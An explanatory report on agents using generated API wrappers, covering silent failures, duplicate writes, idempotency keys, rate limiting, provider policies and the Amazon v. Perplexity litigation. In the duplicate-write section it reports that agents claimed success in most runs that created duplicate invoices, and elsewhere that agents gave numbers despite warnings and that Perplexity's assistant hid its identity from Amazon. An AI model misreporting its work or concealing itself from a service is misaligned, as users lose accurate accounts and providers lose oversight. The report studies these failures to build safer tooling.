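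The Printing Press has reviewing agents look for security and correctness problems in the generated code, with up to three rounds of fixes. If a fault is in the parts that every generated CLI shares, the agents list it for the generator's developers instead of patching it. This makes sense for maintenance, but the user of a new CLI may still have the fault until the developers fix it.

### Wrappers from public libraries

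A user can avoid most of this work by installing a CLI that someone else has generated and properly checked. The Printing Press's public library carries the description "Endorsed, tested, and community-contributed", and Trendshift's *mvanhorn/printing-press-library* shows 119 contributors. "Tested" could mean the full set of live tests or only the quick check on an account with three invoices. A user should look for the acceptance file, which records which tests were run.

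Once installed, the program normally has the user's permissions, including access to files unrelated to accounting. Anyone handling real data should read the source code, build that exact version and keep using it until they have reviewed the next one. The skill file needs the same review, because the model will treat its contents as instructions.

A shared collection of agent tools can contain many faults even when nobody intends harm. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, which gives agents access to scientific databases. They used a language model to compare documentation, websites, APIs and wrappers and suggest possible faults, then ran test questions through an agent. Two of the researchers checked the 198 test cases for 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures.

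Of the failures, 52 were traced to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers. The most common problem was missing data or fields. For example, the API for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, supplied a field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper omitted it. An agent using that wrapper could receive valid records without being able to tell which ones counted towards the classification.

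Singh and colleagues tested cases where they already suspected a fault, so their 91 failures don't mean that nearly half of all calls go wrong. They looked for lost information, not for stolen credentials or hidden code. But their method of comparing the wrapper with both the API and the website is worth copying. It would have exposed the invoice fault quickly, since the website would show 240.

### When the API changes

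A wrapper that passes every check can still fail later if the API changes. getcommit.dev's *Seven days our CLI silently lied to 297 users* (2026) is a developer's account of such a failure in proof-of-commitment, a CLI that warns programmers about software packages that would be dangerous if an attacker took over their publisher's account. The CLI looked for a label that was exactly `CRITICAL`, but on 9 May the API began to return longer labels, such as `CRITICAL: sole publisher + >10M downloads`, which did not match.

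For seven days, the CLI displayed every critical package as healthy and exited with code 0. One of them was axios, which attackers had compromised in March with stolen credentials. The developer found the mistake while reading the code for another reason. The existing tests checked scores and the shape of the output, which were still correct. No test checked that the CLI displayed a known critical package as critical. The developer has since added one.

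A comparison with the specification might also have missed this change. If the specification defined labels only as text, both the old and new labels conformed to it. A specification that listed the permitted labels would have revealed the change if somebody had compared it with live responses after 9 May.

Researchers have automated part of this comparison. *MINER* (2023) describes a method by Godefroid and colleagues that uses RESTler to record the traffic from different versions of an API and looks for differences. A customer can't usually run an old version of someone else's service, but can save responses from a test account and repeat the same requests later. Changed values are normal, but new fields, missing fields and unfamiliar labels are worth checking.

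Singh and colleagues recommend testing tools when they go into use and periodically after that. For `ledger`, a small set of read-only tests could run every night, and the full set could run after any update to the wrapper, the specification or the provider's published API version. The nightly tests should check the row count even after somebody has fixed the missing pages. Suppose the fix makes `ledger` fetch pages until one contains fewer than 100 invoices. With 240 invoices, it receives pages of 100, 100 and 40, stops correctly and passes every test. If the provider later lowers its maximum page size to 50, and silently reduces larger requests to that maximum as six of the APIs tested by Dip and colleagues do, `ledger` will stop after the first page and print only 50 invoices.

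## What do agents do when a call fails or returns wrong data?

When the provider in the last example lowers its page size, the result is a silent failure. The agent that runs `ledger` gets 50 invoices and no error, so it has no reason to stop. Explicit errors and unknown outcomes are easier to notice. In an explicit error, the server or the wrapper reports that the request failed, for example with a 429 or a 404. The outcome is unknown when the reply never arrives, because the server may or may not have acted.

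The right response differs in each case. After an explicit error, the agent can usually correct the command, or wait and retry. If the outcome is unknown, retrying may bill a customer twice. After a silent failure, retrying will often return the same wrong answer.

### Explicit errors

Agents seem to cope well with errors that soon clear up. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, gave agents 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and made some of their tool calls fail. One experiment compared kinds of fault. Each condition had 80 runs (20 tasks, two agent designs, two attempts), so the published percentages convert into small counts:

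| Injected faults | Pass rate | Runs passed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 97.5% | 78 |
| Mixed | 96.25% | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but they differ from mixed faults by only two runs and from timeouts by four, so chance could easily have produced this order. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old. Some agents gave up on a task after a rate-limit error when they could have waited and tried again. A wrapper can help by printing how long to wait.

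The timeout result covers only the case where the agent can safely repeat the command. Gupta's test program replaces the call with an injected timeout, so the tool never runs. A real timeout can also arrive after the server has done the work, and repeating the command could then do the work twice.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found similar resilience in newer models. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and injected API, login and tool-calling faults with a probability of 0.2. Most of the models kept nearly all of their fault-free accuracy. Many had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. If each call fails independently one time in five, three attempts in a row will all fail less than 1% of the time, so an agent can get past most of these faults by retrying.

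Persistence doesn't help when a tool stays broken. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified failure reports from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and injected faults in the same proportions. By weight, about 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they recur on every call until someone repairs them, and 71% were explicit errors. The full experiment ran each combination of 25 tasks, three agent programs, two models and three conditions three times, for a total of 1,350 runs.

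With these faults, the average task-completion score given by a language model fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 420 of the 450 runs with faults, rarely crashing or running out of time, but mostly gave worse answers. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because an agent that reports a broken tool still hasn't completed the task. People tend to report faults that persist, so Iannillo and colleagues describe the mix of faults as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail.

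Some agents answered without using a tool. In one run, the model did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Converting units from memory does little harm, but an agent can't know a firm's overdue invoices that way. Faults weren't the main cause, since the same pattern appeared in 21 of the 450 fault-free comparison runs, against 27 runs with faults.

The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the one with 20 billion, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from the larger model, and both models come from one family, gpt-oss. The result is a reason not to assume that a bigger model will handle faults better, but it is little evidence about the strongest current models. The agent program may matter more. Scores fell by almost a point less with LangChain than with the other two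 programs, but this difference was only borderline significant, and one of the others ran into nearly four times as many faults per run.

### When the reply is lost

Suppose that the firm's owner asks the agent to bill customer c_88 for 600 dollars. The agent writes:

```
ledger invoices create --customer c_88 --amount 600
```

1. `ledger` sends a POST request, and the server creates invoice `inv_1077`.
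2. The connection breaks before the reply arrives. `ledger` prints "request timed out" and exits with an error code.
3. The agent takes this to mean that there is no invoice and runs the command again.
4. The server receives an ordinary request for a new invoice and creates `inv_1078`.

This time the reply gets through. The agent tells the owner that it has created the invoice, and the customer receives two bills for the same work.

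An idempotency key prevents the second invoice. The client chooses a label for this particular invoice and sends it with the request:

```
POST /v1/invoices HTTP/1.1
Host: api.ledger.example
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c...
Idempotency-Key: 8f21

{"customer": "c_88", "amount": 600}
```

The server creates `inv_1077` and stores the key 8f21 with its reply. When the second request arrives with the same key, the server finds the stored entry and resends the original reply without creating anything. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes the payments company Stripe as working this way. A repeated key with the same parameters returns the original charge, while a repeated key with different parameters produces an error. The second rule catches an agent that changes the amount between attempts.

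The key has to stay the same. If the second request carries the key 9c04, the server will find no entry for it and create `inv_1078`. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the possible responses to a timeout under each of the states the first request could be in. Applied to the invoice, their comparison looks like this:

| State of the first request at the timeout | Resend, same key | Resend, new key | Don't resend |
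|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and will never run | 1 invoice | 1 invoice | 0 invoices |
| The server is still working on it | 1 invoice | 2 invoices | 1 invoice |
| The server has created the invoice | 1 invoice | 2 invoices | 1 invoice |

The agent can't tell which of the three cases applies, and only resending with the original key produces exactly one invoice in all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore count a retry as justified only if the original key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the first request ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An unjustified retry may still turn out well by luck.

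### Who keeps the key

Something on the client's side has to store the key between attempts, which is awkward for a command-line tool like `ledger` that keeps no state between commands. If `ledger` generates a random key each time it starts, the key will protect any retries that `ledger` makes itself, but not a retry the agent makes by running the command again.

The wrapper could save the key to a file before it sends the request and reuse it when the agent repeats the command. The harness could keep the key, or the agent could pass it as an option such as `--idempotency-key 8f21`. The first request must include the key, because adding one after a timeout gives no protection if the original request arrived without it. Servers also keep keys for a limited time, 24 hours in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, so an agent that resumes the job two days later can still create a duplicate.

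Another option is to compute the key from the request, so nobody has to remember it. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time period into one hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input. This works as long as the inputs don't change between attempts. If the period is an hour, a first attempt at 10:59 and a second at 11:00 will have different keys. The keys will also differ if the model rewords the invoice's description slightly on the second attempt.

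*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a tool layer that computes the key from only some of the fields, which would avoid the problem with the description. If the same key comes back within 24 hours, the tool returns the first result. But sometimes a firm means to send the same customer two invoices for the same amount on one day. The tool would then return the first invoice as if it were new, and the firm would fail to bill 600 dollars and would see no error.

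A computed key therefore has to include a value that differs between two intended invoices, such as an order number. If no such value exists, assigning and storing a separate key for each invoice the owner wants is safer. Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry with that one.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports keeping keys away from the model. They showed models a timeout, the original key and clear rules for using it, and in some versions also a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in all 40 trials without the second key, and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original key only 10 times, retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times.

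Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, used the right key every time. The result may not carry over to normal use, because the misleading label suggests that the wrong key is correct and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning. Still, `ledger` should avoid printing old keys in its error messages where possible.

### How often agents duplicate a write

Li has run the largest study of duplicate writes, with 25,930 test runs in a simulated environment called Limbo. The agents worked with six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and a program compared what they did with each service's own record of completed actions. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, counting only runs in which the fault occurred:

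| What went wrong | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Server acted, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server acted but returned a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| Request still on its way at the timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Network delivered one request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models almost never made the mistake in the invoice example. After a timeout, they usually checked whether the service had acted before trying again. A sentence reminding the agent to do everything exactly once also helps, especially with weaker models. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate for faults that such a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%.

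Checking whether a request succeeded before retrying it doesn't prevent duplicates if the original request is still on its way. Suppose that `ledger` times out after 30 seconds and the agent lists the customer's invoices. It doesn't find the new invoice, so it sends the request again. After 90 seconds, the original request reaches the billing system and creates a second invoice.

Li proves that no policy based only on checking can prevent duplicate invoices if requests can be delayed for an unlimited time. If the first request is lost for good, the agent has to resend it at some point or the customer never gets an invoice. Until then, the agent can't tell a lost request from a very slow one, so it will also resend when the first request is only slow. The slow request will then arrive later and create a second invoice.

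Waiting before the check works only if the longest possible delay is short and known. In Limbo, a rule that waited two minutes succeeded 99% of the time when every delayed request took 90 seconds, but even a one-hour wait succeeded only 84% of the time when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Without such a rule, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate, mostly because they waited for the service's lists to update and not for the missing request.

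Idempotency keys worked much better. In the original environment, only billing and one social media service accepted them. When Li let every write that needed a key accept one, agents supplied keys in 98% of runs without special instruction, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key created a duplicate. Two retries used a new key, which in one case was the old key with `-retry1` added, and both created duplicates.

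Li added a layer that retried calls up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors without telling the model, as many client libraries do. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the layer repeated writes before the model could check whether they had succeeded. A generated wrapper that automatically retries every request would have the same fault. It should retry a POST automatically only if the request carries an idempotency key that the server honours.

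For services without keys, a wrapper can partly reduce the risk of duplicates by checking whether a write went through before resending it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a check that can return "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the wrapper resends only after a "no". For an invoice, the check compares the number and the amount, because an interrupted write may leave a record with missing fields. They report far fewer duplicates with similar task success. But they told the comparison agents to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the improvement over an ordinary agent is probably smaller.

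Li tested a similar check and found that it barely helped the stronger models, which already checked for themselves. When one version told gpt-6-sol that the harness would check before any repeat, duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%, apparently because the model relied on the promised check and asked a person for help less often. Agents usually asked a person when they could not look up the result, and they created fewer duplicates on those services (13%) than on services where they could look it up (28% to 31%).

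These percentages don't show how often real customers are billed twice, because Li chose when faults happened and how long requests were delayed. Real services may rarely deliver a request a minute late. The study does show that the owner can't rely on the agent to mention a duplicate. The main experiment had 1,279 runs with a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed.

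### Wrong data that looks right

Unlike a timeout, a silent failure gives the agent no reason to check the result, and even a warning may not change its answer. Dip and colleagues, who found the ignored filters in public research APIs, also tested how agents react to such faults. They asked agents to count the records in a 400-item catalogue that met two or three conditions. In some runs, the server ignored a condition, joined the conditions with "or" instead of "and", or capped the total. It always returned a 200 status, which indicates success, and repeating the request produced the same wrong number.

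Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4%, more than the two other GPT-5.6 models in the test.

The researchers' program, SilentGuard, runs inside the harness and applies their counting check while the agent works. It sends the extra queries itself to see whether the number of records meeting a condition and the number failing it add up to the total.

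It made a big difference what the harness did after a failed check:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers in runs with a fault |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% |

Agents that were warned noticed the problem but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence dropped, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Letting agents leave the question open helped some models much more than others, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%. Withholding the number worked for all seven models, because they no longer had to decide whether to trust it.

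In runs with a fault, agents with SilentGuard answered "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of runs had one, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of the questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, the agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. A firm about to send reminders to customers would probably be better off with no answer than a wrong one.

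### False alarms and blind spots

The counting check did not measurably reduce accuracy on tasks without a fault, where the seven models answered 84.9% correctly both with and without SilentGuard. Checks learned from earlier responses, such as the usual range of a value, are less dependable, so SilentGuard only warns when one of those fails. A language model judge that saw the counting check's results flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but also 13.9% of those without one.

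The check can't detect a fault that affects all its queries consistently. Suppose the firm has 240 invoices, four of them for a customer named "Harbour", and the server wrongly matches "Harbour Dental" too. The server would report 11 invoices for Harbour and 229 for everyone else, which add up to 240, so the check would pass. An API that silently leaves the same archived invoices out of every query would also pass.

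To measure such blind spots, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing SilentGuard and ran 216 counts through the harness without a model. Without the check, 132 of the counts were wrong. SilentGuard's check missed 53 wrong counts and let them through. It also withheld 43 correct counts because the fault had distorted the extra queries but not the answer.

An alternative version tried to repair suspicious counts by calculating them another way. It returned 79 correct counts, compared with SilentGuard's 41, but it also returned 102 wrong ones and marked 49 of those as verified. A user could not tell those 49 from correct counts, so withholding suspicious counts looks like the better default for anything that leads to a payment or a deletion.

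A simpler check worked as well as SilentGuard when the documentation was wrong. The researchers gave agents instructions for nine real APIs with one filter name changed, and the agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Comparing each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejecting unknown names reduced this to 21.0%, compared with 21.3% for SilentGuard, which includes the same check. A compiled wrapper can do much the same check if its specification has the right names. The check misses badly formatted values for valid parameters, such as a date the server can't read. Swapping one filter value for another caught most of those errors.

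Sending every call twice and using the second reply is a poor substitute for these checks. On a different benchmark, it completed 60.4% of tasks when the fault disappeared after one call, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. In the catalogue test, where the fault persisted, it left 74.4% of the answers wrong. It also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A wrapper can reasonably repeat a read that looks suspicious, though this sends extra requests to the provider, but it shouldn't repeat a write such as `ledger invoices create`.

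## How can agents' calls overload or misuse a service, and what holds them back?

Repeating one suspicious read adds very little to a provider's load, but an ordinary instruction can add a lot. Suppose the firm from the earlier examples also answers customers through an online help desk, which its agents use through a wrapper called `desk`. The owner asks what customers complained about most this year, which means reading 5,000 tickets.

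`desk tickets list` returns 100 tickets per request, so the full list takes 50 requests. The list gives only each ticket's number, subject and status, so the agent then fetches every ticket separately to read the messages:

```
5,000 / 100  +  5,000  =  5,050 requests
```

If the provider allows 100 requests a minute, this takes a little over 50 minutes. If 20 agents do the same job, perhaps because 20 employees ask similar questions, they make 101,000 requests. If they share one credential under the same limit, they need almost 17 hours.

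Nearly all of these requests fetch a single ticket. If the API can include the messages in the list and the wrapper offers that option, 50 requests are enough. The Printing Press's `--compact` option drops fields to save tokens, but it can end up using more. An agent that later needs one of the dropped fields may fetch every record again, one at a time.

Automation platforms have the same problem. According to *n8n Puts Per-Key Rate Limits and Idempotency Keys on Its Public API* (2026), the workflow company n8n introduced its rate limits because each workflow step runs once for every item in a list. A step that calls an API therefore calls it 1,000 times for a list of 1,000 items.

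An agent that issues each command itself is at least slow. At five seconds per command, the 5,050 requests would take seven hours. But most agents with a shell would write a loop:

```
for id in $(cat ids.txt); do desk tickets get "$id" --json; done > tickets.json
```

This saves a lot of tokens and removes the delay between requests. It also makes approval less useful, because a harness that requires the owner's approval before every command will require it only once for all 5,000 fetches. The Printing Press's designers expect heavy use, and their introductory document on pkg.go.dev justifies every flag by saying that an agent will call it "thousands of times a day".

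### Retries in three layers

Failures can multiply the requests further. The library that sends `desk`'s requests might try each one three times before giving up. If `desk` also calls the library up to three times, and the agent runs `desk` up to three times, one intended request can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

How much this matters depends on how often attempts fail. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶, which equals (1 − *p*²⁷) / (1 − *p*). With retries in only one layer, the sum stops at *p*².

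| Attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer | Average attempts, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 9.42 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

The extra retry layers make almost no difference on a healthy service, so ordinary tests won't reveal them. When the service is already overloaded, most attempts fail, and the help desk job could grow from 5,050 requests to 136,350. The retries could then keep the service from recovering.

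The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry. The wrapper is usually the best place, because it can read the status code and headers and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Its developer needs to know how the client library already handles retries. For example, Cloudflare's *Rate limits* explains that the company's client libraries back off automatically when they reach a limit, so a wrapper built on one of them shouldn't add its own retries. The agent's instructions should cover what to do when the wrapper stops retrying, or the agent will probably run the command again.

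### Staying under the limit

A client can avoid most refusals by pacing its requests. A common method is the token bucket, in which each token is permission to send one request. These tokens are unrelated to login tokens or tokens of text.

```
the bucket holds at most 20 tokens and gains 80 a minute

before each request:
    add the tokens gained since the last update, up to 20 in total
    if there is less than 1 token, wait until there is 1
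    remove 1 token and send the request
```

If the bucket is full, the agent can send 20 requests at once, which keeps short tasks fast, and then one every 0.75 seconds. In any 60-second period, the 20 saved tokens and 80 new ones allow at most 100 requests, which is the provider's limit.

Setting the refill rate to 100 a minute would let the client send 120 requests in the first minute, and the server would refuse some of them. The lower rate avoids this but makes the help desk job take 63 minutes. With a bucket of five tokens that gains 95 a minute, the job would take 53 minutes, but the client could send only a small burst.

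### Waiting after a refusal

Pacing can't prevent every refusal, since the provider may be overloaded for other reasons. With exponential backoff, the client waits longer after each failed attempt. It should also add a random delay and follow the server's `Retry-After` header if there is one:

```
for attempt = 1, 2, 3, 4:
    reply = send(request)
    if the status is neither 429 nor 503:  return reply
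    if attempt = 4 or the retry budget is empty:  return reply
    if reply has Retry-After:  wait = Retry-After + random(0, 5)
    else:                      wait = random(0, 2^attempt)
    sleep for that many seconds
```

Without the header, the longest possible waits are 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The random part of the wait matters when several agents share a limit. If the server refuses 20 agents at once and they all wait exactly two seconds, they will retry together and fail again. When the server specifies a wait, the random time is added to it, so no agent retries too early.

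The code returns other errors at once because waiting won't correct a wrong identifier or a missing permission. Writes also need an idempotency key. Very long waits are better left to the harness. If `Retry-After` specifies 40 minutes, `desk` should print the time and exit with its rate-limit code. Otherwise the harness may treat the command as hung, stop it and let the agent start it again.

The retry budget limits retries across the whole job:

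```
start the budget at 10
each new request adds 0.1
each retry costs 1
if less than 1 is left, stop the job
```

This budget allows at most 515 retries over 5,050 requests. If the service is completely down, the budget runs out during the fourth request, after 14 attempts. A limit of four attempts per request would instead let a loop of 5,050 requests make over 20,000 attempts during the outage.

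### Why each process can't keep its own limit

These algorithms have to keep state between requests, but a command-line tool normally loses that state when it exits. In the loop above, the shell starts `desk` 5,000 times. If the bucket is in the program's memory, each new process starts with 20 tokens, uses one and exits, so no process ever waits, even though the token bucket code is correct. The retry budget has the same weakness.

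Long-running processes don't solve the problem either. Twenty MCP servers that each allow 100 requests a minute can together send 2,000 a minute on the same credential. Giving each server a fixed share of five a minute would keep the total within the limit, but an agent working alone would then need almost 17 hours for the help desk job, and a twenty-first agent would still break the limit.

All the processes therefore need to share one bucket. On a single machine, the bucket can be a small file that each process locks, updates and unlocks before each request. Agents on several machines can send their requests through a gateway, a small server that holds the credential and the bucket. The gateway also counts requests that an agent sends with `curl`, as long as the agent has no other copy of the credential. It should serve agents in turn and reserve some capacity for other programs, so that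 a job with 5,000 fetches doesn't delay an urgent reply to a customer.

The shared quota must count requests the way the provider does. Cloudflare allows 1,200 requests in five minutes for each user or account token, and 200 a second from each IP address. GitLab (2026) applies its new limits to each user and each top-level group of projects, so 20 tokens that belong to one user still share one limit. Separate tokens help tell agents apart but don't add capacity.

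Some servers also report how much of the quota remains. In Cloudflare's format, the following header means that the client has 50 requests left and that the next period starts in 30 seconds:

```
Ratelimit: "default";r=50;t=30
```

A gateway that reads this can slow down to about 1.7 requests a second before the server refuses any. Reading it is more reliable than only counting the gateway's own requests, because another program may be using the same quota without going through the gateway.

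### What a local copy costs the provider

When agents ask many questions about the same tickets, a local copy of the data can save far more requests than careful pacing. One process downloads the tickets with 5,050 requests, and all 20 agents search the copy without contacting the provider. This replaces the 101,000 requests the agents would otherwise make. If 200 tickets change the next day and the API can list just the changed tickets, the update takes 202 requests.

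But the first download can put a heavy load on the service. A help desk with two million tickets needs 20,000 requests just for the list, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at 100 requests a minute. The server has to read and send every record, including many that no agent will ask about.

The API's pagination method also affects the load on the database. With offset pagination, the client asks the server to skip some records and return the next 100. Many databases still have to read the skipped records, so returning the 100 records on page 50 means reading 5,000. Fetching the full list of 5,000 tickets this way takes 127,500 record reads, and fetching two million takes about 20 billion. With cursor pagination, the client sends back a marker for the last record it received, and the database can usually continue from there. pkg.go.dev lists cursor pagination among the features of the Printing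 Press's generated tools, though it can help only if the API supports it.

Every generated `sync` command also has a `--concurrency` option, which runs several downloads in parallel. The sync finishes sooner but sends just as many requests, which raises the peak load. Total requests also grow with the number of database copies. Twenty agents on separate temporary machines may each start with an empty database and download everything, which would cancel the benefit of syncing.

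A single request is better than a full download for answering a question about one ticket. Before the first sync, a wrapper could get the total from the server and print an estimate, such as "5,050 requests, about 51 minutes". The owner could then decide whether the copy is worth making, or check whether the provider offers an export file, which would be easier for them both.

### How providers are responding

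In September 2026, GitLab said it expected the load on its platform to grow several-fold that year, and it mentioned agents among the workloads it wants to keep fast. It didn't say what share of the load comes from agents, so the announcement doesn't show how much of the growth they cause.

GitLab's new limits for free accounts and for requests without a login took effect on 19 October, with paid plans to follow in January 2027. Without a login, each IP address can make 60 requests an hour. At that rate, a job like the help desk one would take three and a half days. The limit applies even to a paying customer's automation if it sends no credential. A generated wrapper that fails to log in because of a defect in its specification could therefore work on public projects and then stop after 60 requests, and the user might never suspect that the missing login was the cause.

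GitLab scheduled two four-hour trial periods before the change so that customers could see how their programs behaved. It says almost all users were already within the new limits, though some heavy automation would exceed them. It advises users to log in, combine requests, cache results, obey `Retry-After` and use exponential backoff. It is also working on a way for customers to buy extra capacity.

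According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*, growth driven by AI coding and agents put severe strain on GitHub's reliability. Neowin reports that the company began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 had concluded that it needed to prepare for thirty times the current scale. Useful requests can overload a platform just as accidental ones can, and most of this traffic may be work that users wanted.

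Prices are also changing. *Rethinking The API Free Tier In The Agentic Age* (Lane, 2026) describes many changes in the economics of APIs, focusing on the free tier. GitHub has moved its Copilot coding assistant to usage credits from 1 June. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reports that Musk cut the allowances for Grok Bot, xAI's agent, in November because its costs were too high relative to revenue. Copilot and Grok Bot are AI products with their own costs, so these changes are weak evidence about the load that agents put on other companies' APIs.

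An agent's owner can also face a large bill if an API charges for each request. At one cent per request, the calls from the 20 agents in the example would cost $1,010. If the provider also charged for failed attempts, retries in three layers could raise this to $27,270. GitLab's announcement doesn't mention runaway bills or suspended accounts, and it's hard to say how often accidental overload leads to either. A spending cap at the provider is still a sensible precaution, because a cap inside the wrapper can fail along with the wrapper.

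### Accident and deliberate scraping

An accidental loop differs from a deliberate attempt to copy a site's data, but the two can look alike in a server's logs. Reddit's lawsuit over alleged scraping for the AI company Perplexity concerns deliberate collection. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that a New York federal judge largely refused in December to release the data company Oxylabs from the case. The judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs merely because it also offers its services for legitimate purposes. The ruling allows the claims to continue but doesn't establish that they are true.

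A rate limit applies regardless of the client's intent, to a scraper as much as to a badly written loop. GitLab says its limits keep any single workload from slowing the platform for everyone else. Blocking an account is a harsher response, so the owner of a faulty agent has good reason to make the mistake easy to recognise. The wrapper can help by logging in with the owner's credential, naming itself in the `User-Agent` header, which identifies the calling software, and stopping when the server refuses a request.

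### Interfaces the provider never offered

An official API usually has documentation, published limits and a company that expects programs to call it. A wrapper built from captured traffic, or one that reuses a logged-in browser session, often has none of these.

The absence of a published limit isn't permission to send any number of requests. The Printing Press speeds up until it gets a 429 error, which at best finds the highest rate the server accepts. That may be much higher than the rate the provider would agree to. A provider that never expected outside programs may also enforce no limit, in which case the first sign of trouble could be a slow website.

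Whether a user has agreed to terms of service that forbid automated access is a separate legal question from whether someone has broken a computer-access law. The main US law of this kind, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. It allows criminal penalties and civil lawsuits.

*Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how courts have narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorised access by using permitted information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and other western states, held that scraping publicly available data isn't access without authorisation.

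But hiQ eventually lost. A lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. A favourable ruling under the CFAA therefore doesn't make a wrapper lawful in other respects. The ruling about public data also doesn't cover wrappers that work behind a login.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

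The most relevant case for agents concerns Comet, a browser from Perplexity with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser on the user's machine then makes the requests to Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in the `User-Agent` header, so Amazon couldn't use the header to recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

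Perplexity argues that its assistant is the user's agent, so a customer who may log in and order something by hand may also choose software to do it. A company spokesman defended the right of users "to choose whatever AI they want", as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Several organisations supported Perplexity in court. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) also lists Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes a separate brief with the ACLU against a broad reading of the access laws.

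Amazon replies that a customer's permission isn't enough to admit another company's agent to its store. In its October 2025 letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery. It also argued that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and that hiding the agent made it harder for Amazon to manage security risks. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon said in its complaint that it had to build new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic.

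Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, since agents don't look at advertisements and PYMNTS puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion. Its security concerns may still be valid. The argument that an agent acts on its user's behalf seems strongest when the agent works openly and does roughly what the customer would otherwise do by hand. It is much weaker when the agent hides its identity or sends 5,050 requests in 50 minutes.

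In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant away from Amazon while the case continued. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. The order was on hold during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. The judges first concluded that Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's. They then considered whether Perplexity used the assistant as its means of access, and decided that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't be the one that gained access either, because the CFAA applies to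 persons and the assistant is a tool.

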